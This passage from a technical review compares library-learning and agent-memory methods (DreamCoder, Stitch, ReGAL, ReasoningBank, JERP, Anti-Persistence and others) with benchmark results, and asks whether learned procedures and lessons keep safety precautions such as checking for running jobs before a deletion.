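where the product runs over all tasks and the maximum over all rewritings ρ of the solution to task x. P(L) is higher for shorter libraries, and P(ρ | L) is higher for programs that are short when written with that library. When a task consists of inputs and outputs, P(x | ρ) is 1 if the program reproduces them and 0 if it does not. Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum of lengths, which DreamCoder minimises:

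length of the library + total length of the shortest rewritten solutions

The rewriting is necessary because two programs can share a pattern even when their code differs. In one example, DreamCoder had solved two tasks, doubling every number in a list and subtracting one from every number. Both solutions went through the list and changed each element, but the change was written into the middle of the code. DreamCoder rewrote them so that the change became an argument. The code they then shared was *map*, a standard function that applies any operation to every element of a list. These two short programs had about 10¹⁴ possible rewritings, which DreamCoder could search in minutes because it stored them in a compact structure with about a million nodes.

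Functions in the library can also call earlier ones. Working with lists of numbers, DreamCoder first learned a function that filters a list, then used it to write one that finds the largest element. It used that function to find the nth largest element, and used the result to sort a list. DreamCoder found the sorting program, which has five function calls, in less than ten minutes. The same program has 32 calls in the original language, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that finding it by brute force would take more than 10⁷² years.

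### What DreamCoder learned to solve

DreamCoder's clearest gains were in editing text. One such task is to abbreviate names after seeing a single example, in which "Alan Turing" becomes "A.T." The system trained on 128 generated tasks and was tested on 108 others from a 2017 competition. Given ten minutes per task, it solved 3.7% before learning and 79.6% afterwards, and its average search time fell from 235 to 40 seconds. With the competition's more generous limits on time and computing power, it solved 84.3%, slightly more than the best entry's 82.4%. Later programs designed for text solved nearly all of these problems.

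In two other domains, DreamCoder wrote programs that drew pictures or built towers of blocks. It solved nearly all of the tasks held out from training, while none of the alternatives solved more than 60%. The alternatives included versions without the neural network or without new library functions. DreamCoder also beat versions that stored entire solutions as functions, so finding the parts that solutions shared helped more than remembering whole solutions.

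In a test on physics, the system started with arithmetic and general functions for lists. After eight cycles it could express 93% of 60 physical laws and mathematical identities. It first developed functions for vectors, and later an inverse-square law that covered both gravity and electrostatic force. The system trained on these same laws, so the result doesn't show how well it would do on new ones.

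Ellis and colleagues also found that the system tended to solve more tasks when its library had more layers of functions (a correlation of 0.79). This is weaker evidence than the comparisons, because library depth and the number of solved tasks both tend to increase during training.

### Stitch: searching from the top down

DreamCoder produces an enormous number of rewritings and then looks for patterns in them. Bowers, Olausson and colleagues (2023), in *Top-Down Synthesis for Library Learning*, took a different approach with a tool called Stitch, which builds a pattern piece by piece and checks at each step where it occurs. They illustrate it with three programs that contain these expressions, here in ordinary notation:

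- 3 + (2 + 4) × 2
- 3 + 4 × (3 + x)
- 3 + x × (2 + 1)

Stitch might start with the pattern "3 + □", where the box stands for anything. This pattern fits the three whole expressions and the "3 + x" inside the second one. If Stitch fills the box with a product, the pattern becomes "3 + α × β" and fits only the three whole expressions. Filling a box can remove places where a pattern fits but never add any.

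This gives Stitch an upper limit on what it can gain by continuing. A function can't save more than the size of the expressions it replaces. The four expressions that match "3 + □" have 7, 7, 7 and 3 symbols, counting numbers, variables and operators, for a total of 24. If Stitch had already found a function that saved more than 24, it could skip every pattern that begins with "3 + □".

The best function in this example is "3 + α × β". Each call replaces three symbols (the 3, the plus sign and the multiplication sign) with the function's name, so the three calls save six symbols. The function's body takes five, so the net saving is one. A more general pattern would fit in more places but save less in each, and a more specific one would do the reverse.

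Bowers and colleagues ran Stitch on the programs that DreamCoder had found in five domains and let both systems learn the same number of functions. Stitch compressed the programs at least as well as DreamCoder in four domains. In the fifth, list processing, it usually did better but sometimes did worse, because it can't learn some functions that take other functions as arguments. Stitch took tens of milliseconds per function, which was 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than DreamCoder, and used less than a hundredth of the memory. It ran on one processor, while DreamCoder had eight.

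Stitch was fast enough to process larger collections. Bowers and colleagues tested it on eight sets of 250 programs each for technical drawings and block structures. For each set, Stitch learned up to ten functions from 80% of the programs and applied them to the other 20%. The held-out programs became 2.55 to 11.57 times shorter, depending on the set, compared with 2.57 to 12.00 times for the training programs. DreamCoder couldn't find any functions in these sets, even with hours of computing time and 256 GB of memory.

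The learned functions applied to new programs from the same source. However, the designers of these program sets deliberately filled them with structures that repeat at several levels, and an agent's ordinary work may be less regular. Bowers and colleagues also measured only how much shorter the programs became. Shorter programs are often easier to find, but they didn't test whether the library helped to solve new tasks.

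The two methods can work together. A version of Stitch that first applied one step of DreamCoder's rewriting learned all five of the functions that had required DreamCoder's most compute-intensive setting, including *map* and *filter*. It took less than an hour, while DreamCoder took more than two and a half days.

### ReGAL: refactoring with a language model

DreamCoder and Stitch work on programs in a compact mathematical notation, but most agents write in languages such as Python. *ReGAL* (Stengel-Eskin, Prasad and Bansal, 2024) used a language model to refactor Python programs, restructuring them without changing their results. The method groups programs for similar tasks and gives the model one group at a time, starting with the easier groups. The model proposes helper functions and rewrites the programs to use them.

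ReGAL then runs each rewritten program and checks whether its result matches the original's. If it does, ReGAL can add the helper functions to the library. If not, ReGAL gives the model the error for another attempt. ReGAL also periodically prompts the model to repair functions that fail some of their tests. For example, a function for drawing triangles might have a small size written into it and fail when a task requires a medium one. If a function keeps failing and the model can't improve it, ReGAL deletes it.

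The next table gives the accuracy of CodeLlama-13B, a small open model, with and without the library. The model was given ten example programs in both cases.

| Task | Basic operations only | With ReGAL's library |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing shapes | 45.6% | 57.1% |
| Reasoning about dates | 42.8% | 68.9% |
| Crafting items in a text game | 18.8% | 26.9% |
| Algebra | 14.0% | 17.6% |
| Questions about tables | 29.1% | 27.9% |

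Accuracy rose in 21 of 25 comparisons across these five types of task and five models, all of which are now old. It stayed the same in one comparison and fell in three, all in mathematics. In a harder version of the crafting game, with objects that never appeared in training, the library raised accuracy from 7.8% to 11.4%, or about three more tasks out of 76. Accuracy rose to 14.9% after ReGAL deleted functions that did badly on a few other tasks with unfamiliar objects. Some of the original functions were apparently too specific, even though they had passed their first tests.

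Running the programs is a good way to catch mistakes, but it covers only the cases that somebody runs. Suppose five cleaning programs all check for running jobs before they delete a directory, but no job happened to be running when they were used. If the language model left out the check when rewriting them, the new program would give the same results on those cases and pass, despite having lost a safety constraint.

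The rewriting rules in DreamCoder and Stitch avoid this problem because they preserve what a program does for every input. But DreamCoder favours short programs that fit its examples, so it probably wouldn't have included the check in the first place. A check is more likely to survive when tasks fail without it. In the crafting game, an agent can't make an item without the right ingredients, and several of the functions ReGAL learned there check for them.

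### Programs and automata fitted to behaviour

Library learning can also describe how an existing agent behaves. In *Learning of Generalizable and Interpretable Knowledge in Grid-Based Reinforcement Learning Environments*, Eberhardinger, Maucher and Maghsudi (2023) used reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) to train neural networks to walk through a maze and play simplified versions of two Atari games, Asterix and Space Invaders. They recorded what each agent saw and did, then searched for short programs that chose the same action at every recorded step. One such program turns left if there is a wall at a certain position and otherwise moves forward. DreamCoder's abstraction phase then collected the parts that these programs shared.

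The programs could imitate stretches of up to 50 steps, while a complete run could last 1,000. Eberhardinger and colleagues warn that explanations based on such fragments can be wrong, and that programs for longer stretches are more reliable. A short stretch contains few events, so many different rules can fit it. A program that turns left at walls also resembles a constraint against walking into them, though the agent may have learned to turn only because bumping into a wall wastes a step.

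A larger library did not always help. In Space Invaders, a variant of the system that used a language model to write programs built a library of 23 functions, compared with DreamCoder's 15, but it imitated the agent less well than the same language model without a library. It tended to use complicated library functions where a few basic operations would have been enough.

In *ATLAS*, Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues (2026) described behaviour with automata instead of programs. An automaton is a set of states and the possible transitions between them. They studied an LLM agent for penetration testing, which tries to gain control of a deliberately vulnerable computer to reveal its weaknesses. They recorded 20 runs on each of 12 test machines. A language model sorted the agent's commands and the computer's responses into categories, merged categories that meant the same thing and relabelled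 every run with the final categories. The Alergia algorithm then arranged the runs in a tree and merged points from which the runs continued in similar ways. The result is a Markov chain, an automaton with a probability on each transition.

These chains show habits that are hard to see in a single run. After finding a weakness on one machine, for example, the agent exploited it immediately in only 30% of cases and otherwise kept exploring first. The chains can be large, but Lopez-Miguel and colleagues reduced one from 57 states to 7 by keeping only the shortest paths to success.

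They also used the chains to guide two smaller models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters. The table shows how often these gained control of the machine in 60 runs.

| Guidance from the chain | 8-billion model | 14-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0% | 1.7% |
| The most common successful steps | 1.7% | 11.7% |
| A short written strategy | 8.3% | 11.7% |
| A longer written guide | 8.3% | 21.7% |
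| One suggested step at a time | 28.3% | 38.3% |

Small models struggled to keep their place in a list of instructions, so tracking their position in the chain and suggesting only the next step helped. This mode also detected repetition and dead ends, which may account for part of the gain. The experiment shows that one model can benefit from another's experience, but it didn't test whether that experience applies to new machines, because the smaller models worked on the same 12 machines that the chains described.

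A chain built from 20 runs is weak evidence of what an agent would never do. An action that the agent takes in 10% of its runs has about a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of appearing in none of the 20. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues suggest that the chains could serve as monitors to detect departures from expected behaviour. Such a monitor could enforce a kind of constraint, but it would probably also flag harmless actions that the agent had never needed before.

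### A library makes actions easier to find

Adding a function to a language can make a program it shortens much easier to find, while making other programs only somewhat harder to find. Suppose a language has 20 functions and the search treats them as equally likely at every position. A particular six-symbol program then has a probability of 1 in 20⁶, or 1 in 64 million. If a new function shortens this program to two symbols, the language has 21 functions and the program's probability rises to 1 in 21², or 1 in 441. For another six-symbol program that can't use the new function, the probability falls to 1 in 21⁶, or about 1 in 86 million.

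A library therefore changes which actions are likely without forbidding any. From the 199 harmless deletions, a learner might extract a function that deletes a build directory and recompiles the project. If the original programs didn't check for running jobs, the function wouldn't either, and the agent could repeat its accident with a single call. If they did check, the function would be safe to call, but the agent could still delete the directory without it.

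A designer can change this by removing the basic operations. *Learning Reusable Agent Subroutines from Experience* (Lei, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called ARISE that replaces the agent's original tools for a task with procedures the agent has learned. ARISE is used for reasoning problems, but the same design could stop a coding agent from using the bare delete command. The prohibition would then come from the designer's choice of tools, and the agent would also lose any harmless action that its library did not include.

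### Counting reuse in TroVE and LEGO-Prover

A library can affect behaviour only if the agent uses it. The papers on TroVE and LEGO-Prover, two systems for mathematics, reported that learning a library improved accuracy. TroVE solves word problems by writing Python programs. For each problem, a language model writes five solutions from scratch, five with a new helper function and five with a function from the library, and TroVE chooses an answer by majority vote. LEGO-Prover translates proofs from English into a formal language that the program Isabelle can check. Its library stores lemmas, smaller proven statements that might be useful in later proofs.

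Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024), in *Library Learning Doesn't*, counted how often these systems reused what they had stored. When they reran TroVE on 3,201 questions, it learned only 15 functions, not counting imports of standard Python tools. Correct solutions reused two of these, a test for perfect squares once and a test for prime numbers twice. LEGO-Prover had learned over 20,000 lemmas, and 1,233 of them appeared in the prompts for its successful proofs. Only one lemma appeared word for word in two solutions. Using a looser test, which looked only for a lemma's name, they found six.

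They then tested both systems without reuse. Without its library, but still with 15 attempts per problem, TroVE did better in three of the four subjects they tested. In number theory, for example, its accuracy rose from 25.8% to 29.0%. It did slightly worse in geometry, although the library there contained only import commands. For LEGO-Prover, they gave each problem its own library so that no lemma could pass from one problem to another, and the system solved only one problem fewer.

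The TroVE test is fairly convincing because it removed the library and kept everything else much the same. The LEGO-Prover test used only 12 problems and two trials, so lemmas had little chance to be reused. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues attribute TroVE's gains to making many attempts and taking a vote, and LEGO-Prover's mainly to retrying failed steps.

### Can a stored item help without a call?

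The LEGO-Prover paper defends against this kind of count by arguing that many lemmas are useful as examples even when a proof can't call them directly. This is plausible, since programmers often copy old code and adapt it.

Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2025), in *LLM Library Learning Fails*, tested this defence by measuring how much of a lemma's text reappeared, in the same order, in the finished proof. Lemmas in the model's prompt reappeared more than other lemmas the same model had written, so the model did adapt what it saw. But this difference vanished when the researchers counted only lemmas that reappeared in at least two proofs. The model seems to have rarely used a lemma for more than one problem. Of 273 successful proofs, 19 contained a lemma copied word for word, and none of these lemmas appeared in a second proof.

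Their measure would miss a lemma that gave the model an idea which it then expressed differently. But if this happened often, LEGO-Prover should still have solved more problems than a system without a library. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues compared it with Draft-Sketch-Prove, which repeatedly asks the model for a formal proof. Each LEGO-Prover attempt took about six times as much computation, or 14 times with the model o3-mini, so they compared the systems at equal numbers of attempts and at equal computation. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

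| Model and share of the test set | Draft-Sketch-Prove | LEGO-Prover, equal attempts | LEGO-Prover, equal budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, all problems | 35.9 | 25.8 | 17.5 |
| GPT-4o, 20% of problems | 23.1 | 29.3 | 23.8 |
| o3-mini, 10% of problems | 19.4 | 27.8 | 15.3 |

With the two stronger models, LEGO-Prover's advantage disappeared once the budgets were equal. An equal budget left it only 4 to 17 attempts per problem, which may be too few to build up a useful library, so the researchers also gave Draft-Sketch-Prove more attempts. It kept up with LEGO-Prover or did better. For o3-mini, they couldn't afford to continue until the budgets matched, so the evidence for that model is weaker.

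These results don't carry over to DreamCoder, which could hardly have found its sorting program without earlier functions. A language model has seen a great deal of code and can often write a test for prime numbers from memory, so it gains little by calling a stored one. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues suspect that TroVE's problems were also too diverse, and that Python's standard tools already covered most of what the problems had in common. A library might be more useful for procedures that a model can't know in advance, such as how a particular company restarts its servers.

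Models may also need a reminder to use the library. ReGAL's functions appeared repeatedly in test programs, but its prompt told the model to think about which functions were relevant before writing any code. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found that the model rarely used the functions without this instruction. An agent could likewise overlook a stored function that deletes directories safely.

### Newer libraries and what they measure

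Papers on more recent systems report much more reuse, but they don't all measure the same thing. In *LAGO* (2026), an agent hands parts of its task to procedures that it either takes from a library or creates on the spot. Between 78.8% and 86.4% of these procedures came from the library. As *LAGO* acknowledges, this figure measures how often the agent retrieved a procedure, not whether the procedure helped. LEGO-Prover also retrieved lemmas regularly and gained little from them.

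*What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (2026), a critical review, argues that the effect of a library is not the sum of the effects of its individual skills, and that comparisons should include the resources used to gather the experience. *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?* (2026) proposes judging a library by how well other agents solve problems with it, since ordinary tests show only that its code is correct.

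ARISE provides better evidence that the content of a library can matter. It keeps the trajectories that ended in a correct answer and has a language model label each step with its type of reasoning, such as checking an alibi in a murder mystery. The model then writes a general procedure in ordinary language for each of the most frequent types. When the agent later uses one of these procedures, a separate call to the language model carries it out without access to the agent's earlier steps.

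Lei and colleagues tested the same library in three forms on five types of task, including murder mysteries, basketball contract rules and meeting schedules. The table shows average accuracy on held-out problems.

| Form of the library | DeepSeek-V3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| No library | 38.8% | 68.2% |
| Text that the agent can look up | 51.8% | 66.1% |
| Python tools | 48.3% | 69.8% |
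| Separate calls to the model | 67.4% | 77.7% |

Gemini did slightly worse when it read the procedures than when it had no library, but running the same text in separate calls raised its accuracy by more than nine points. The extra calls alone don't explain this gain. When Lei and colleagues kept the calls but replaced the procedures with a generic instruction, Gemini's accuracy fell from 78.4% to 67.7%, about the same as without a library. ARISE's comparison with other learning methods is less clear, because it also had the highest average cost on DeepSeek-V3.

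ARISE's way of choosing procedures would work badly for constraints. It writes a procedure only for types of step that occur at least three times, so it would leave out a precaution the agent had needed only once or twice. It also learns only from successes, so it gets no information from failures caused by a missing precaution.

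## Storing written lessons, and how mistaken ones return

Libraries of frequent procedures tend to leave out a precaution that an agent needed only once. An agent can instead write a sentence about an accident and read it before later tasks. This works after a single accident and needs no theory of the domain. However, the sentence lacks the proof that explanation-based learning would supply, and most systems, unlike RIMRULE, don't rerun the failed task to test it.

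### Reflexion and ExpeL

*Reflexion* (2023) introduced an early version of this idea. After an attempt, a language model turns the score, which may be only pass or fail, into a short text that the agent reads at its next attempt. Over 12 rounds of learning, Reflexion agents outperformed strong baselines by 22 percentage points on ALFWorld, a text game with household tasks such as heating an egg and putting it on the table.

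The implementation in *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) holds at most three reflections in memory. Once the memory is full, each new reflection replaces the oldest. If the coding agent used this memory, its reflection on the crashed test job would disappear after three more failures, even if those failures had nothing to do with deleting files.

*ExpeL* (2023) extended the approach from one task to many. Its agent gathers experience on a set of training tasks, extracts general insights and uses them on other tasks. All the insights fitted into the model's input, so the agent didn't need to search for relevant ones, though according to *ExpeL*, an agent that runs for longer might have to.

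### Agent Workflow Memory

*Agent Workflow Memory* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) stores routines for using websites, called workflows. A language model reads one or more trajectories and picks out parts that are likely to recur. For example, from a task to buy dry cat food, it might extract a workflow for finding a product, with a variable in place of "dry cat food". Each workflow has a description of its goal and a series of steps. Each step contains a description of the page, the reasoning behind the action and the action as code.

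The system can write workflows from correct examples before testing, and these stay fixed during testing. Without such examples, it writes workflows as it works. After each task, a language model judges whether the agent succeeded. The system extracts workflows from the trajectory and adds them to memory only if the model judged the task a success. Each website has its own memory, which is included in the agent's input when it works on that site. This procedure only adds workflows, so a bad one stays in memory.

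Wang, Mao and colleagues tested the second version with GPT-4 on WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on five websites, and it solved 35.5% of them. The same agent framework without workflows solved 23.5%, or 15.0% when it saw pages in the same simplified format as the workflow agent. Many WebArena tasks share a template with others, which would make it easy to benefit from copying, but the workflow agent also did better on a subset with only one task per template, solving 33.2% compared with 20.5% without workflows.

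The judge sometimes marks a failed attempt as successful, and the resulting workflow can then make the agent perform worse. Agents also had trouble recognising when to depart from a workflow. In one example, a website responds to "New York" with a list of nearby airports, and a fixed sequence of actions has no step for choosing one.

For constraints, what the judge checks matters as much as how accurate it is. The judge checks whether the agent did what the user asked, so even an accurate judge could pass the deletion that crashed a colleague's job. Extraction would then replace the directory's name with a variable, producing a workflow that recommends the same deletion for every project.

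### ReasoningBank

A system that also learns from failed attempts could at least store a warning. *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes one that stores short pieces of advice instead of routines. Each item has a title, a one-sentence description and a main text with the reasoning or strategy. After every task, a language model labels the attempt a success or a failure. The system extracts strategies from successes and pitfalls from failures, usually several items per attempt.

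To retrieve items, the system converts the new task into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and looks for past tasks with similar embeddings. It then adds the items from the closest matches to the agent's instructions. As in Agent Workflow Memory, the system stores new items alongside the old ones. Ouyang and colleagues show advice on one topic developing from "find navigation links" into careful checks of the search results, but the procedure doesn't remove the earlier, cruder versions.

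On four of WebArena's five sites, ReasoningBank raised the success rate of Gemini 2.5 Flash from 40.5% to 48.8% and that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 41.7% to 46.3%. Agent Workflow Memory reached 44.1% with Gemini and 40.8% with Claude, slightly below the 41.7% Claude achieved without memory.

Ouyang and colleagues also measured how much failures helped on the shopping tasks. Gemini solved 39.0% of these without memory, 46.5% with lessons from successes, and 49.7% with lessons from failures as well. Failures added about three of the eleven percentage points gained. When they gave failed attempts to Agent Workflow Memory, its score fell from 44.4% to 42.2%, probably because it treats every trajectory as a routine to copy.

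The judge's labels matched the benchmark's verdicts on only 72.7% of the shopping tasks. To see how much these errors mattered, Ouyang and colleagues simulated judges of different accuracy by flipping correct labels at random. The agent did about equally well with judges that were 70% to 90% accurate, and best with a perfect one. But real judges' mistakes are unlikely to be random. A judge that overlooks crashed jobs will probably overlook most of them, and the memory will then contain the same bad advice many times.

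In *Beyond Outcome Feedback*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran ReasoningBank with two newer models. The table shows average success rates over three attempts per task. The unseen part of ALFWorld uses rooms that don't appear in training, WebShop is a simulated online shop, and ScienceWorld is a text game with simple science experiments.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, no memory | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, ReasoningBank | Qwen3.5-Flash, no memory | Qwen3.5-Flash, ReasoningBank |
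|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, seen | 68.6% | 75.2% | 65.0% | 73.1% |
| ALFWorld, unseen | 74.9% | 75.4% | 70.4% | 79.6% |
| WebShop | 42.3% | 39.7% | 51.7% | 49.3% |
| ScienceWorld | 47.0% | 48.3% | 42.0% | 46.7% |

ReasoningBank still helped on average, but it made both models slightly worse at shopping. Zhang and colleagues were testing a competing method and may have tuned ReasoningBank less carefully than its developers did.

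Their own method checks whether a lesson helps by attempting the same training task several times with it and several times without it. Each attempt receives a loss,

loss = (1 − y) + (1 − PQ)

where y is 1 for success and 0 for failure. PQ, the process quality, depends on the length of the attempt, invalid actions, repeated loops and how early the first error occurred. A lesson gains credit if the attempts that used it had a lower loss. With this method, both models solved about 80% of the WebShop tasks, although the agent also saw complete successful trajectories from similar tasks, so the lessons don't deserve all of the credit.

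This test is much better than a judge's opinion, but it could penalize precautions. Suppose every attempt succeeds, but a lesson about checking for running jobs adds one step and lowers PQ from 0.90 to 0.88. Before any rescaling, the lesson's credit is 0.10 − 0.12 = −0.02. The lesson would lose credit on every task where no job was running, which is nearly all of them.

### Finding something to compare a failure with

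RIMRULE needed a correct trajectory for every failure. ReasoningBank can instead attempt a task several times and compare the attempts. With five attempts at each shopping task, the success rate of a randomly chosen attempt rose from 49.7% to 53.0%.

Fang, Isahagian and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems*, also use attempts in which the agent made a mistake and recovered. For example, an agent might try to check out of an online shop, get an error because it has no payment method, add one and try again. This trajectory contains both the mistake and its correction. They also extract tips from clean successes and from successes that took unnecessary steps. On AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated apps, the tips raised one measure of success on held-out tasks by up to 14.3 points.

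Neither approach would have helped much with the deleted directory. Repeating the task would be unsafe outside a sandbox, and the agent couldn't have recovered by itself because the error appeared in a colleague's job, not in the output of the agent's own commands.

### Updating rules and weights together: JERP

Even a correct lesson can stop being useful. Li notes that stored skills become outdated as tasks, tools, safety constraints and backbone models (the language models behind the agents) change. A model still in training changes constantly. A rule that corrected a common mistake in the first week may be pointless or misleading by the fourth, because the model now makes different mistakes.

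Ye and Yu (2026), in *Joint Learning of Experiential Rules and Policies for Large Language Model Agents*, address this with a system that they abbreviate as JERP. It keeps a pool of written rules for each task and updates the rules and the model's weights from the same trajectories:

1. The agent reads the highest-scoring rules for a task and attempts it eight times.
2. A reinforcement learning step makes the actions in better-than-average attempts more likely and those in worse-than-average ones less likely.
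3. A second language model, whose weights stay fixed, compares the attempts with earlier successes at the same task and edits the rules.

The second step uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which gives each attempt an advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If two of the eight attempts succeed with a reward of 1 and the others get 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each success then has an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the rewards. The third step can still produce a useful rule even then, because the second model reads what happened in the attempts.

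The second model can add a rule, rewrite one, merge several, or vote a rule up or down. Each vote changes a rule's score by a fixed amount, and JERP deletes rules whose scores fall below a threshold. A merged rule gets the highest score of the rules it replaces.

JERP solved 61.5% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 57.8% for GRPO without rules and 21.8% for Reflexion. On WebShop, it solved 64.1%, compared with 56.2% for GRPO. The rules helped most on tasks with an intermediate requirement, such as cleaning an object before putting it away, where the success rate rose from 50.7% to 65.4%. GRPO without rules did better on the two simplest types of task.

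Ye and Yu also tested a version that wrote its rules once, at the start of training, and never updated them. It improved more slowly than the full system. This is consistent with rules becoming outdated, but the fixed rules also came from much less experience. A stricter test would use rules drawn from as many trajectories as the full system's rules, all from an earlier stage of training.

JERP is meant to let the weights gradually absorb reliable behaviour. But once the agent checks for running jobs without a reminder, the written rule to do so may seem useless and lose votes until JERP deletes it. The constraint then exists only in the weights, where nobody can read it or notice if later training weakens it.

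Mistaken rules can leave traces in the weights too, since training continues while the agent follows them. Deleting the text doesn't undo those updates.

### How a deleted rule comes back

Agents with fixed weights have a similar problem in their stored trajectories. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou call it error reproduction and separate it from ordinary reuse. In ordinary reuse, the agent retrieves a faulty rule and follows it again, and deleting the rule puts an end to this. Error reproduction takes three steps:

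1. The agent follows a faulty rule during a task.
2. The memory stores the trajectory, including the actions that the rule led to.
3. A language model later summarises the trajectory and writes a new rule with the same fault.

The third step doesn't require the original rule. Suppose the coding agent stores the overly broad lesson "never delete anything", so it compiles into a new folder every time. After 20 successful tasks, somebody notices that the disk is filling up and deletes the lesson. The 20 trajectories remain, and in all of them the agent created a new folder and the project compiled. A language model that looks for patterns in these successes could easily write "always compile into a new folder", a rule that doesn't mention deletion but would keep filling the disk.

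Wang and colleagues break the risk down into three probabilities for each time the system writes a new rule. The first, q, is the probability that the input includes a trajectory from a task in which the agent had a faulty rule in front of it. The second, α, is the probability that the new rule is faulty, given such an input. The third, η, is the probability that the memory accepts this faulty rule. The probability of all three together is

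q × α × η

For example, if q is 0.4, α is 0.3 and η is 0.5, the result is 0.06, or six faulty rules for every hundred the system writes. Removing the affected trajectories from the input would reduce q to zero, and a perfect admission test would reduce η to zero. Deleting the original rule reduces future exposure to it but doesn't change the trajectories that already exist. The formula doesn't show that faults multiply, because α also counts new rules that may be faulty for unrelated reasons.

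Removing a bad tip and the later tips it influenced would require good records. Fang and colleagues link each tip to the trajectory it came from, so someone who finds a bad tip can trace its origin. To find the later tips, they would also have to know which tips the agent had read before each trajectory. Wang and colleagues recorded this, but only for their analysis.

### Writing guidance afresh for each task

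The proposed remedy, Anti-Persistence, keeps trajectories and outcomes but no rules. For each new task, the agent either reads similar past trajectories directly or has a language model write guidance from them. The guidance can describe useful actions, an overall plan or mistakes to avoid. After the task, the agent stores the new trajectory and throws away any guidance.

In one constructed example, an agent has to heat an egg. Its memory contains an attempt that failed because it tried to heat a tomato without picking it up, and another in which it put a potato on the table before heating it. The language model turns these into prohibitions, such as not heating an object unless the agent is holding it. The model would write new advice for the next heating task.

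The agent chooses between raw trajectories and the three kinds of guidance by looking up as many as ten similar tasks and checking what worked. It normally picks the option with the highest score:

score = average reward + 0.5 × √(ln N / n)

Here N is the number of tasks the agent looked up, and n is the number in which it used that option. The average gives more weight to similar and recent tasks, and the reward drops by 0.05 whenever writing guidance took an extra model call. The second term raises the score of options the agent has rarely tried. Suppose all ten tasks have equal weight. If warnings about mistakes led to success both times the agent used them, they score 0.95 + 0.54 = 1.49. If descriptions of useful actions worked in two out of four tasks, they score 0.45 + 0.38 = 0.83.

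Anti-Persistence reliably prevents the reuse of an old rule, but it doesn't rule out error reproduction. As Wang and colleagues acknowledge, bad guidance can still shape a trajectory, and a language model can later draw the same bad advice from that trajectory. In the example of the full disk, the 20 trajectories would remain available as evidence for compiling into new folders. Still, bad guidance influences only one task before it disappears, instead of every task that retrieves it.

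### Results with three models

Wang and colleagues compared Anti-Persistence with memories that stored only trajectories, only abstractions (written rules and summaries) or both. They used three benchmarks and three backbone models. In each of ten rounds, the agent attempted 50 training tasks and updated its memory. The researchers then froze the memory and tested the agent on held-out tasks. The table gives the percentage solved after the tenth round, averaged over three runs with different random seeds.

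| Model and benchmark | No memory | Trajectories | Abstractions | Both | Anti-Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, ALFWorld | 29.3 | 41.6 | 42.7 | 33.3 | 54.7 |
| Llama-4-Scout, WebShop | 33.3 | 45.3 | 37.3 | 35.3 | 46.3 |
| Llama-4-Scout, ScienceWorld | 9.4 | 20.0 | 18.9 | 7.2 | 30.6 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 70.4 | 84.4 | 84.7 | 81.9 | 96.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 36.0 | 50.7 | 38.3 | 47.0 | 54.0 |
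| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ScienceWorld | 27.2 | 43.8 | 34.0 | 36.3 | 52.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B, ALFWorld | 72.7 | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.3 | 97.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B, WebShop | 43.3 | 48.0 | 45.3 | 51.3 | 53.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B, ScienceWorld | 44.2 | 51.7 | 46.7 | 56.3 | 54.1 |

Anti-Persistence averaged 59.9%, compared with 53.5% for stored trajectories, 49.0% for abstractions and 49.3% for the joint memory of both. With Gemma on ScienceWorld, it came second to the joint memory, but the gap was smaller than the standard deviation of its own results (6.3 points). Reflexion also beat it with Gemma on ALFWorld, by 98.0% to 97.3%. Anti-Persistence averaged about 9.3 model calls per task, nearly the same as the 9.5 for stored trajectories.

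The paper's title is stronger than the results in this table. Abstractions improved on having no memory in all nine settings, and the joint memory did so in eight. The table supports the narrower claim that stored abstractions usually helped less than the trajectories they came from. The title better fits some of the results for ExpeL, which Wang and colleagues also tested. With Llama on ALFWorld, ExpeL solved 7.2% of the tasks, compared with 29.3% without memory. It also did worse than no memory with Llama on ScienceWorld and with Gemma on WebShop, but better in the other six settings.

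Only one score in the table fell below the result without memory. With Llama on ScienceWorld, the joint memory scored 7.2%, compared with 9.4% without memory. This drop is not clear evidence that the agent followed a faulty rule, because the agent seems to have given up almost immediately on most tasks. It made only 1.15 model calls per task, compared with 5.25 when it had trajectories alone. Wang and colleagues say that this pattern fits early termination but that they haven't established the cause.

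### Does the fault really return through the trajectories?

The most direct experiment varied only whether the agent stored its written guidance. Discarding the guidance gave better results in all four settings.

| Model and benchmark | Guidance discarded | Guidance stored |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, ALFWorld | 54.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout, WebShop | 46.3% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 96.0% | 92.7% |
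| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 54.0% | 47.3% |

This is good evidence that storing guidance caused the lower scores in this system, but it doesn't show how. The agent may have reused faulty guidance directly, or old advice may have distracted it from the task. Either could produce these results without any fault passing through a trajectory.

Wang and colleagues traced the ancestry of stored rules to check whether flaws passed from older rules to newer ones. They flagged a rule if the agent's success rate was at least five percentage points lower on held-out tasks where it retrieved the rule than on those where it didn't. In most of the six settings they examined, rules with a flagged ancestor were more likely to be flagged than rules without one. The largest gap was 55 percentage points, with Llama on ALFWorld.

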